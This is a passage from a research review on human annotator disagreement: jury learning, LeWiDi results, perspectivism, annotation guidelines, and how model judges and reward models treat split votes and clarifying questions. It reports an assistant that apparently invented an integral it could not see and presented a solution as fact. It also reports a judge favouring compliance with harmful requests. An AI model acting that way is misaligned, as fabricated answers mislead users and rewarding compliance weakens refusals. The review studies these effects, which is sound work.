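| Emotion | 63.0 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Humour | 54.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Language inference | 40.8 | 44.4 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Hate speech | 75.1 | 76.7 | 74.9 | 74.2 |

For known annotators, the gains range from under 2 points to more than 17. For new annotators, the embeddings don't help on any of the five tasks, and they make results worse on sentiment. Deng and colleagues fairly describe the loss on new annotators as minimal for four of the datasets, but the lack of any gain matters more, because the model learned about particular people and most of an assistant's users never labelled its training data.

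Larger versions of the language models did little better than smaller ones on these datasets. That makes sense if the missing information is about the annotator, since understanding the text better isn't enough to predict whether a particular annotator will find a joke funny.

### Choosing a jury

A developer who models annotators individually must still decide whose predictions should count. If the developer takes the majority of all annotators, the people who happened to sign up for the work decide the outcome. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes this choice explicit. In its example of a filter for toxic comments, the developer might give women and Black annotators more seats on the jury because they are common targets of online harassment.

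The developer sets the composition of the jury, for instance six men and six women with equal numbers from four racial groups. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset and predicts how each would rate the comment. It repeats the draw many times, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages. The developer can see how the jurors voted and how many other juries with the same composition would have decided differently. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision.

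Gordon and colleagues had 18 moderators of online communities design juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the juries implied by the original dataset, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. Their system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on merged labels. Its average error in predicting the merged rating was also lower, at 0.27 points compared with 0.41.

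The accuracy figures show that the system can represent individual jurors fairly well. The 14% of decisions that changed doesn't measure accuracy, because there is no answer key for which jury was right. Someone who thinks the original annotators were a suitable group could see every changed decision as a mistake. Jury learning makes the developer's choice of jury visible but doesn't show that the choice is right.

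The jury also partly answers a complaint about soft labels, which show only how many people disagree. Gordon and colleagues argue that a developer making a decision usually needs to know who disagrees and why. The jury shows who disagrees, but the developer still has to guess why from the text and the jurors' backgrounds.

### How well the methods predict disagreement

LeWiDi, short for Learning with Disagreements, is a series of competitions in which teams build models for the same datasets with unmerged labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which had two tasks. Systems predicted the soft label of each item in one task and the label each individual annotator gave in the other. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

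The organisers replaced cross-entropy with distances between the predicted and actual soft labels because earlier research had found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively. For labels without an order, they used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between each label's predicted and actual shares. A prediction of (0.9, 0.1) for a vote of (0.6, 0.4) has a distance of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. For rating scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the predicted and actual ratings are on the scale. Suppose half the annotators rated a reply 1 for sarcasm and half rated it 2. Predicting that everyone chose 1 gives a distance of 0.5, while predicting that everyone chose 6 gives 4.5.

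The table compares the best system on each dataset with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent distribution or label in the training data. Lower distances are better, and 0 is perfect. The distances can't be compared across datasets.

| Dataset and judgement | Annotators | Soft-label distance, baseline | Soft-label distance, best | Per-annotator error, baseline | Per-annotator error, best | Best system |
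|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC, sarcasm from 1 to 6 | 872 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 | Opt-ICL |
| MultiPICo, irony or not, in nine languages | 506 | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 | Opt-ICL |
| Par, paraphrase from -5 to 5 | 4 | 3.231 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.080 | twinhter |
| VariErr NLI, language inference | 4 | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.124 | twinhter |

Opt-ICL, the overall winner, is a language model trained first on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement and then on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's label, it receives as many of that person's earlier labels as fit in the prompt. Twinhter, a smaller model based on BERT, learns from each pair of text and annotator separately.

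The best systems all beat the baseline, but by very different margins. On irony, the best soft-label distance was 0.422, which means that the predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. At predicting individual annotators' irony labels, the best system was right about 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline.

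On the paraphrase dataset, by contrast, twinhter's predictions of individual annotators' labels were off by 0.8 points on the 11-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. The same four people had labelled all 500 items and written an explanation for each label, and all three leading systems used the explanations. An ordinary preference dataset with hundreds of annotators and no explanations is much more like the irony dataset.

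*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up system, which shows GPT-4o ten of an annotator's earlier labels, asks it to predict the next one, and then combines the predictions for all annotators into a soft label. The system picked up annotators' personal habits well. For example, one of the four paraphrase annotators often gave a 0 to unrelated questions where others gave a negative score, and the system imitated this.

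But their models often predicted that everyone would agree on items that looked straightforward but divided people. In one item, a post recalled when a person could live on a few small coins, and somebody replied "How old are you?" More than half the annotators read the reply as ironic. Part of the success on rating scales may therefore come from learning how each person uses the scale, which helps predict labels but has little to do with whether the text can be read in two ways.

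The organisers note that the top three systems all predicted individual labels first, then built soft labels from them, and take this as a sign that understanding annotators improves predictions in general. The results on individual datasets are more mixed. PromotionGo, a team that used no information about annotators, scored 0.428 on the irony soft labels and tied statistically with Opt-ICL. Another team tied for first place on the language inference soft labels with a method based on the text. They had a language model write 128 explanations for each item and measured how much the explanations split into groups that didn't imply one another. As with Davani and colleagues' simpler model, predicting how much people will disagree doesn't always seem to require knowing who they are.

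### What an annotator's background can predict

If an annotator's earlier labels aren't available, the only information about them may be their age, gender or nationality. But it's hard to know in advance which demographic traits will matter. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of sentiment labels that found systematic differences between racial groups but not between genders. In another study, on the safety of chatbot conversations, neither race nor gender made a substantial difference alone, but combinations of the two did.

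GRASP can test this for each task. It divides the agreement within a group by the agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that group membership has little connection with the labels, and a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To check whether a high ratio could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and count how often the shuffled data give a ratio as high as the real one. The method needs many labels. In one of the paper's two datasets, 104 people rated all 350 conversations, and in the other, about 4,300 people rated 4,554 posts.

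A difference between groups can change the majority label and still be a poor guide to how a particular person will label. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another consider a comment toxic. A developer who hires only from the first group will usually get a different majority label from one who hires only from the second. But someone who guesses an annotator's label from their group will be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

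The LeWiDi results fit this. Giving Opt-ICL an annotator's earlier labels produced large gains, while demographics had a negligible effect. Demographics did help one smaller model, a version of RoBERTa, and nationality and ethnicity helped the most. The difference may be partly because the larger system already had each person's earlier labels, so a demographic profile added less. The profiles in the sarcasm dataset contained only age and gender, and some of that information was missing.

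Other researchers are building demographics into the model's structure. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tests whether this captures annotators' perspectives better, and its comparisons include jury learning and annotator embeddings. A stricter test would use annotators whose labels the model has never seen. LeWiDi-2025 couldn't run this test because everyone in its test data also appeared in the training data, which Leonardelli and colleagues list as a limitation.

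The juries in Gordon and colleagues' system have seats for particular demographic groups. The system fills each seat with a specific person from the dataset and predicts that person's rating, so two jurors from the same group can disagree.

### Perspectivism

These methods can preserve disagreement, but whether a dataset should do so depends partly on its purpose. Perspectivists hold that it generally should when people have good reasons to differ. They draw partly on CrowdTruth, which Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty set out in their 2015 article "Truth Is a Lie". Plank describes its central idea as a range of reasonable interpretations. On this view, the distribution of labels is the finding, and a model's answer can be more or less acceptable to people instead of simply right or wrong.

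Perspectivism has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version keeps the separate labels because they help a model predict the majority label. Some of Plank's examples do this by adding the soft label as a side task during training. This version depends on improving accuracy, and gains of this kind were small or mixed in the emotion studies. The stronger version doesn't depend on them because it drops the majority label as the target and tests the model against the whole distribution or against individual annotators, as LeWiDi-2025 did.

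Xu and colleagues say researchers first treated human label variation as noise to remove, and later as a signal that improves models. They propose a third stage, in which it is valued as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They reason that people use assistants for advice and open-ended work, and that assistants can influence users' decisions and political beliefs. If preference data record only one view, everyone else's values are lost before training begins. They conclude that developers should treat pluralism as a design principle, even at extra cost.

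They want developers to choose annotators the way careful survey researchers choose respondents, by defining the population first, setting quotas for its groups, and correcting afterwards for groups that are still underrepresented. They cite an analysis which found that the makers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. For situations that need a single decision, they suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions with it.

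The weak point in this argument is deciding which variation to protect. Xu and colleagues exclude annotation errors. They cite Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences as evidence that errors explain fewer than 25% of the disagreements, but that study had no way to identify annotators' mistakes. The idea of pluralistic values also fits some disagreements better than others. People who disagree about whether an assistant should help with a political game may hold different values, while people who chose different answers to "Pretend you are a postgresql server" may share the same values and have guessed differently about what the user wanted. This second kind of disagreement is worth keeping because it may reveal what information is missing, but it could disappear without loss once the user explained.

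### When guidelines should settle the answer

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, defend seeking a single label for each item for some purposes. They distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own judgement, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply written guidelines. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive data, while a social media company enforcing one content policy needs prescriptive data. In prescriptive work, disagreement shows that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear or incomplete, so the labels or the guidelines should be corrected.

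They tested how much guidelines can change. Sixty annotators, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

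A short definition made no real difference to agreement, and annotators who received one tended to disagree about the same posts as those giving a personal opinion. Only the detailed guidelines produced high agreement. Low agreement in a dataset could therefore mean that the task is subjective or that annotators lacked sufficiently detailed rules. Röttger and colleagues criticise datasets that leave this unclear, because their labels are neither a proper survey of people's opinions nor the consistent application of one standard.

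High agreement under detailed guidelines shows only that people can apply the same rule, not that they share an opinion. Choosing the rule is still a value judgement, and Röttger and colleagues warn that it may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. They see an advantage in writing the rule down, though, because outsiders can read it and object. A majority vote provides no written rule to examine. They also accept that no guideline covers every case, so annotators will always need some personal judgement.

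*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes making the rules more traceable by having annotators record which guidelines they applied to each item. Most projects lose this information once the annotator picks a label. With this record, a developer could see whether two annotators disagreed because they relied on different rules or applied the same rule differently.

Preference data for assistants mix the two kinds of task. A developer can legitimately decide that answers must be truthful or that shorter answers are better, and annotators who ignore those rules are making mistakes. But no rule can establish what a particular user meant. If a guideline told annotators to treat every request beginning with "pretend you are" as role-play, they would agree about the PostgreSQL request, but some users would still want the terminal, and the labels would no longer reflect that.

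## What do judges and reward models do when annotators are split?

In most published tests, model judges and reward models pick a side when annotators are split. Judges often name a winner, and ordinary reward models score one answer clearly higher than the other. There is also some evidence that judges give low marks to an assistant that responds to an unclear request with a question.

### How often a judge names a winner

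Zhang and colleagues had a model judge compare pairs of responses from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using the comparison prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for assistants. The judge could name a winner or call a tie. The table shows how often it named a winner, grouped by how the human annotators voted.

| Annotators' votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
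| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, disagreement among annotators made no difference to how often the judge named a winner. On HelpSteer2, the judge named a winner 7 percentage points less often on diverging pairs, so its verdicts may have reflected some of the disagreement, but this gap disappeared on the most strongly divided pairs. The gap could also be due to chance. If the researchers tested the judge on the same 500 held-out pairs as their reward models, it saw only about 120 diverging pairs from HelpSteer2.

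The judge could call a tie, and did so on 57% of the MultiPref pairs that most annotators considered a tie, but on only 26% of those where annotators' preferences diverged. Its tie calls seem to indicate that two answers were about equally good, not that people would firmly disagree about them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal evaluator would declare a tie wherever preferences are likely to diverge. This is debatable because, if three of four annotators prefer answer A, "A" is the best single verdict, and "tie" would wrongly suggest that the answers are interchangeable. The deeper problem is that the judge can only pick a winner or declare a tie, and neither verdict can show that people would disagree.

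The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of answers to harmful requests when annotators disagreed. When one answer complied and the other refused, the one that complied won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both refused, answers that proposed some solution won 74% of the time, while answers that plainly said the assistant couldn't help lost 71% of the time. A developer who prefers short, plain refusals would therefore get lower scores from this judge, even though human annotators disagreed about the same pairs.

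### Questions without an agreed answer

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested judges on about 900 questions chosen because people disagree about them. The questions come from ten datasets and range from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Each has two defensible answers. Where human votes were available, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% of the vote.

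They tested five models in four roles:

1. The model answered the question itself and could say that it was debatable.
2. It compared two short texts, one for each side, and named a winner or a tie. Another copy of the same model had written the texts.
3. It scored each text separately. Equal scores counted as neutral.
4. It judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself.

The table gives the percentage of neutral results, averaged over the ten datasets with equal weight for each.

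| Model | Answering | Comparing two texts | Scoring texts separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 13 | 33 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 0.4 | 29 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 0.3 | 38 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 6 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 11 | 33 | 36 |

All five models were far less neutral when they compared two texts about a controversy than when they answered questions about it directly. GPT-4o, for instance, called 94% of a set of political and social controversies debatable when it answered, but declared a tie on only 18% when it judged texts about them. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that gives balanced answers will be balanced as a judge.

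The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because a model acting as a judge is asked which text is better, rather than about the question itself. It can pick the text that argues its side better without holding an opinion on live music. The models' neutrality when answering also depended on having neutrality as an explicit option. On a set of questions with conflicting evidence on the web, GPT-4o stayed neutral on 85% with that option and 31% without it.

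A judge that uses a coarse scale often gives two answers equal scores, so the ties in the third role do not show that it recognised two defensible positions either. How decisive a judge looks depends heavily on the format of its reply. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports ties on 59.8% of pairs when a judge scored answers separately and on 3.9% when it compared them directly. On pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference ranking placed one answer higher, the direct comparison nearly always produced a winner, and it was the right one 78.5% of the time, so most of those ties came from rounding.

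Radharapu and colleagues also point out that neutrality isn't always desirable. A developer may want a model to take a position on some divisive questions, such as whether drinking alcohol is legal in a particular country.

### Judges of 2026

Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and as of early December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated them exactly with 2026 judges. The closest newer test is *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which used pairs of short answers with qualities that a program can check, such as correctness, completeness and brevity. In 200 of the pairs, each answer beat the other on at least one criterion, and the instructions included no rule for weighing the criteria, so they gave no grounds for choosing a winner.

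GPT-6.1-sol judged each of these pairs in both orders and picked a winner in 176 of 400 verdicts (44%). In 119 of those 176, it didn't mention the assumption it had made to reach a decision. When instructed to withhold a verdict on such pairs, it did so all 400 times and still decided the clear-cut pairs correctly. The reply format changed along with the instruction, so the instruction may not explain all of the change. But the result suggests that a strong judge can withhold a verdict if it is told when to do so.

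The judge must also detect the conflict. Pan and colleagues took 23 MultiPref pairs on which all four annotators agreed that each answer was better in some respect. Under the same rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid verdicts. In all 16, it applied the rule correctly to its own ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but those ratings showed no conflict. These tests involve conflicts between criteria, not between annotators, so they are only indirect evidence of how the model would treat a split vote.

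*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) found that model judges also disagree with each other. In the study, 21 models judged 50,013 pairs of answers. On 23% of the pairs, at least a third of the judges that named a winner went against the majority. Each model also compared the answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of these comparisons. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over the winner, although all 19 found the second plan more specific and nearly all found the first more insightful.

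The judges seem to have weighed the same qualities differently, and each was consistent in how it did so. A developer who uses one judge for a whole dataset therefore applies that judge's weights to every item, including those on which another judge would have reversed the verdict. The judges also differed in more than their weights, since two judges that picked different winners agreed only 66% of the time about which answer had the more correct final result.

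Annotators in MultiPref appear to disagree earlier, when they rate an answer's individual qualities rather than when they weigh those qualities against each other. Pan and colleagues took each annotator's own ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and picked the answer that was better on at least one and worse on none. This pick contradicted the annotator's overall choice in only 0.6% of 2,707 cases. The rate was 28.8% when they used the average ratings of the other three annotators instead. Rating an answer's helpfulness is close to giving an overall verdict, which may be why people disagree about helpfulness more than about specificity.

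When groups of annotators disagree, a judge may also lean towards one group. Jha tested three open-weight judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts'. On pairs where the two majorities differed, one judge matched the crowdworkers' majority 46% of the time, the experts' 34% and neither 20%. Jha doesn't know why, but one untested possibility is that the judges' training data came mostly from crowdworkers. Changing the reply format had a larger effect than this lean. When one judge had to reply with a bare number instead of a short structured record, it repeated its earlier verdict on only 47% of the pairs.

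Adding more judges may not reveal a split either. On the 51 items where all nine of Kohli's models missed the human majority, an average of 35% of the human annotators had chosen the same label as the models.

Some newer results suggest that models do react to human disagreement, but in ways that a single verdict from a single prompt doesn't show. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer that a question was hard to decide, and found that they used this option more as agreement among three human annotators fell. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that most models' labels varied more across prompts on texts that divided human coders.

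### Score gaps in ordinary reward models

A reward model can better reflect a split among annotators, because it can give two answers nearly equal scores. To test whether reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained them from Llama 3 8B on each dataset, once on merged labels and once on every annotator's label separately. They also tested two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, on MultiPref.

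One of their models was trained on merged labels to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5. It scored two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most saw a tie. The average gap was 1.22 points on diverging pairs and 1.34 on the most strongly divided ones, closer to a clear win than to a tie. The gaps on divided pairs were thus similar to the gap on pairs with an agreed winner, though somewhat smaller.

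To test whether the gaps could identify divided pairs, the researchers treated a small gap as a sign of disagreement and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair from among the other pairs. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. All the ordinary reward models, including the two large ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Scores below 0.5 would make sense if the other pairs included human ties, which had the smallest gaps of all.

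Training the Bradley-Terry model on every vote made it less confident but no better at finding the pairs that divided annotators. On MultiPref, its average probability for its favoured answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where annotators agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. Its AUROC for finding divided pairs went from 0.46 to 0.44. To find them, the model would have to recognise from the text alone which requests and answers divide people. In the same experiments, reward models that predict a spread of scores were better at this.

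### Marks for asking a question

An assistant that receives an underspecified request can guess one reading, cover several readings in one answer or ask a clarifying question. Zhang and colleagues compared a model judge's scores for the last two. They used underspecified requests from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that an assistant shouldn't simply carry out, and answers from Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o sorted the answers by type, and the judge scored each one separately. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

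They found a similar pattern in WildBench, a benchmark in which a model judges answers to real users' requests. They used a reward model that predicts a spread of scores to rank the requests by how much five leading models' answers were likely to divide people. They read the 50 most divisive requests, about 5% of the benchmark. Eight were underspecified, and in six of these at least one model had asked a clarifying question. The response that asked the question lost in five of those six.

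Six cases are too few to estimate the loss rate. A judge with no preference would still reject the clarifying answer in at least five of six cases about 11% of the time. The result is compatible with a true loss rate from about 36% to nearly 100%. The cases also come from the most divisive end of the benchmark, so they may not resemble ordinary unclear requests.

In one of the published examples, a user wanted three possible Spanish translations of an odd, suggestive English phrase. GPT-4 Turbo noted the ambiguity, offered three translations and scored 8. Gemini 1.5 warned that the phrase could cause offence, asked what it meant and scored 2. But the request itself called for an answer with several readings, and Gemini's low score may have been for the warning rather than the question.

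Another example is harder to defend, because the higher-scoring answer looks like a guess presented as fact. A user asked for the solution to an integral in a picture but supplied only a web link to it. GPT-4 Turbo said it couldn't view the picture, asked the user to type out the integral and scored 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image, solved an integral and scored 8. It had presumably invented the integral, since the benchmark gave it only the text of the link. Zhang and colleagues class this case as a refusal, so it isn't one of the six.

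### Is the judge biased, or is the fuller answer better?

Zhang and colleagues treat asking a clarifying question and covering several readings as equally valid and regard the lower marks for asking as a bias, but the scores alone don't establish this. Covering two short readings can save the user a turn, and the user can ignore the part that doesn't apply. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people in dialogues about building with blocks rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on their best guess.

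The case for asking a clarifying question is stronger when a request has many readings, when each reading needs a long answer, or when a wrong guess is hard to undo. An assistant can describe two ways to role-play a PostgreSQL server in a few lines, but writing two versions of a 20-page report wouldn't be sensible. An average over all underspecified requests mixes these situations. It may also reflect differences between the requests that prompted questions and those that prompted fuller answers. A fair test would have people and model judges rate a clarifying question and a fuller answer to the same request, and would report the share of human raters who preferred each.

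Human annotators might share the judge's preference. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) argues that people rating a single turn may find an attempted answer more helpful than a clarifying question, even if the answer is wrong. The question's benefit comes one turn later, after the rating. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) avoids this by having simulated users reply to the question first. The preferred response is then the one that leads to the answer the user expected.

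When people do see the rest of the conversation, they seem to value clarifying questions. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who received them were more satisfied and felt better understood than those who didn't. They also spent less time checking the answer and were more willing to use it unchanged, so measuring only satisfaction would overstate the benefit.

Model judges don't mark down every question. In *CLAIM* (2026), GPT-5 compared the output of a system trained to ask for clarification with the output of other models, and the system won more often than it lost against most of them. Human experts and ordinary users showed the same trend. The evaluation used requests collected for research on clarification, and some of the competing outputs were also questions, so it doesn't directly test whether judges prefer questions or answers. The result still makes a fixed bias against questions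 less likely. Judges that score one turn at a time probably undervalue questions in some cases, but nobody has measured how often.

### From a low mark to an assistant that guesses

Zhang and colleagues warn that such judges may unfairly penalise assistants that ask clarifying questions. A judge's verdict could influence an assistant's behaviour through four steps, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

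1. **The judge gives a question a lower score than a direct or fuller answer.** Zhang and colleagues measured this, with older models and, in WildBench, six cases.
2. **Assistants that ask get lower benchmark results.** This follows arithmetically from the first step, but the size of the effect is unknown. In WildBench it would be tiny if the cases they found were the only ones. Five losses of six points each would lower a model's average over roughly 1,000 requests by 0.03 points. A benchmark with more underspecified requests could show a larger effect.
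3. **Training on the judge's verdicts rewards guessing.** This is an inference. Developers do train on preferences from model judges, but none of these studies trained one assistant on a judge's verdicts and another on human ones and then compared how often they asked.
4. **The assistant changes its behaviour to match the reward.** Researchers have measured this in a related setting. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined far too many of them. Adding the penalty made it answer more. Those rewards depended on whether each question was known to be answerable, however, and not on a judge's taste.

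The third step is plausible because a judge that scores a single turn has no later messages showing what the user meant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the people who write "Pretend you are a postgresql server" want role-play and 40% want a terminal. If the judge scores replies as though everyone wanted role-play, it might give a good role-playing answer 8 points and a clarifying question 7. Training on these scores favours role-play. If users scored the finished conversation instead, they might give 8 points for the right kind of answer, 2 for the wrong kind and 7 for a question followed by the right answer. Role-playing without asking would then average 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 points, less than the 7 for asking first.

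Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models trained to follow instructions often commit to one reading of an underspecified request. But this doesn't show that judges caused the habit, since human ratings of single turns could have the same effect. One result also fits poorly with a simple reluctance to ask. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out which object a speaker meant. It asked no question in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases but asked one in 51.9% of the cases that needed none, so it asked about twice as often when it had no need to. A model that had only learned that questions lower its score would have asked few in either case.

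## Can language models reproduce human disagreement?

Language models can reproduce human disagreement only in part. They give some sign of which items will divide people, but they are much worse at estimating what share of people will choose each label. Researchers have tried several ways to get that estimate from single models, and have also tried panels of up to 32 models. The results for preference pairs are among the weakest.

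### Three ways to draw a distribution from one model

Suppose a developer wants to know how people would divide over the two PostgreSQL answers and has only a model judge to ask. There are three common methods:

1. Read the judge's probabilities. Before a language model writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If "A" has a probability of 0.72 and "B" has 0.18, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives (0.8, 0.2).
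2. Ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's answers, and count the verdicts.
3. Ask the model to state what percentage of annotators would choose each answer.

The first two methods measure the model's uncertainty about its own verdict. If the model gives its verdict without reasoning first, counting repeated answers is just a slower way to estimate its token probabilities. Only the third method has the model make a prediction about people. A model could predict with certainty that most people prefer answer A, and also predict that 40% of them don't. Its confidence in "A" would be close to 100%, which would give no information about the minority.

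*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) cites two 2024 studies that trained models on a judge's token probabilities for pairs of answers. One was an early comparison of training on AI feedback with training on human feedback. A target of (0.8, 0.2) from a judge has the same form as a soft label from human annotators, but it records one model's confidence instead of how annotators voted. It indicates human disagreement only if the judge tends to be unsure where people disagree.

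### Are judges unsure where people disagree?

Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing the spread of a judge's probabilities with the spread of human judgements on the same items. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, GPT-4o's correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B's was between 0.14 and 0.24 when it scored the answers, but about zero when it named the better one.

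On HelpSteer2, GPT-4o's correlation with annotator disagreement was 0.36 for correctness and 0.24 for helpfulness, but there was none for complexity or verbosity. There was also no correlation on HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators compared two answers directly. Human disagreement measured from a few votes is noisy, which lowers any correlation, but these figures are still too low for a developer to rely on a judge's probabilities to find contested pairs.

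One reason is that model judges often write an explanation before giving a verdict. When GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench answers, its probabilities had an average standard deviation of 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1 without an explanation, and 0.002 when it wrote one first. Once the model has written an argument for answer A, the verdict "A" is almost certain, so its probabilities no longer reflect any uncertainty it had before the explanation.

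The shape of a judge's distribution can also mislead. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's score distributions almost never had a second peak, unlike some of the human ratings that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied. On a scale from 1 to 99, they had many peaks, but mostly because GPT-4o favours round numbers. In one test, it gave a typical multiple of five a probability of 0.036 and a neighbouring number only 0.002.

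Repeated sampling hasn't done much better. For *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 640,000 responses from GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models with about 8 billion parameters. Each model labelled each text 40 times, ten at each of four levels of randomness. One set of texts was 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people choosing from 28 categories. The entropy of the models' answers correlated with the entropy of the human labels at 0.20 to 0.24. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on human labels from the same dataset, reached 0.47. The human disagreement was therefore partly predictable from the text, but the larger models' samples reflected little of that pattern.

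Adding randomness didn't solve the problem. It raised the open models' correlations from 0.11–0.16 to about 0.2, where they levelled off, while GPT-5.4-mini stayed at about 0.21. Randomness spreads out a model's answers on every text, including the ones people agree on.

Inoshita and colleagues also used human labels to correct the models' label frequencies afterwards. The best correction reduced the distance from the human distributions by 12% to 14% for three of the models and hardly helped the fourth. All four remained much further from the human labels than RoBERTa was. The four models came closest on emotions that people usually put into words, such as gratitude, and did badly on approval, which readers often have to infer.

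### Asking what share of people would agree

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of getting a distribution from a model, repeated sampling and stated shares. They tested both methods on five model sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with three kinds of reasoning, and with and without examples in the prompt, for a total of 60 setups. The tasks, each a choice between two labels, were to detect hate speech, to detect three types of emotion, and to predict which chatbot responses HelpSteer2's annotators preferred.

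If p is the share of annotators who chose the first label, the variance of their labels is p(1 − p). It is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when they split evenly. With p̂ as the model's estimate of p, the study's two measures are:

- VarCorr = the correlation, across items, between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂)
- DistAlign = the average, across items, of |p − p̂|

VarCorr measures whether a model predicts disagreement on the items where people actually disagree (higher is better), while DistAlign measures how far its predicted share of people choosing each label is from the real share (lower is better). A model can do well on one and badly on the other. If 20% of people call a post hateful and the model predicts 80%, both variances are 0.16, but the predicted share is off by 60 percentage points.

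Stated shares beat sampling in 95% of 120 matched comparisons on VarCorr and in 92.5% on DistAlign. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because the sampling prompt was to give the most likely human label. A model that correctly estimated a 60 to 40 split should have given the majority label all ten times. Sampling might do better with a prompt to answer as one randomly chosen annotator.

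Even with stated shares, the match was modest. The best VarCorr any model achieved ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across datasets, and it was 0.23 on HelpSteer2.

Ni and colleagues also tested the models on 200 strongly contested items from each dataset, where at least two annotators dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half. The table shows the average error in the stated share, in percentage points, for prompts without examples. The language-model columns are averages over the five model sizes. The last column is for ModernBERT, a small model trained on thousands of items with several human labels each.

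| Task | Ordinary model, answering directly | Ordinary model, reasoning first | Reasoning model | Small model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response (HelpSteer2) | 27 | 20 | 24 | 9 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| Positive emotion | 29 | 24 | 26 | 15 |
| Negative emotion | 28 | 22 | 26 | 15 |
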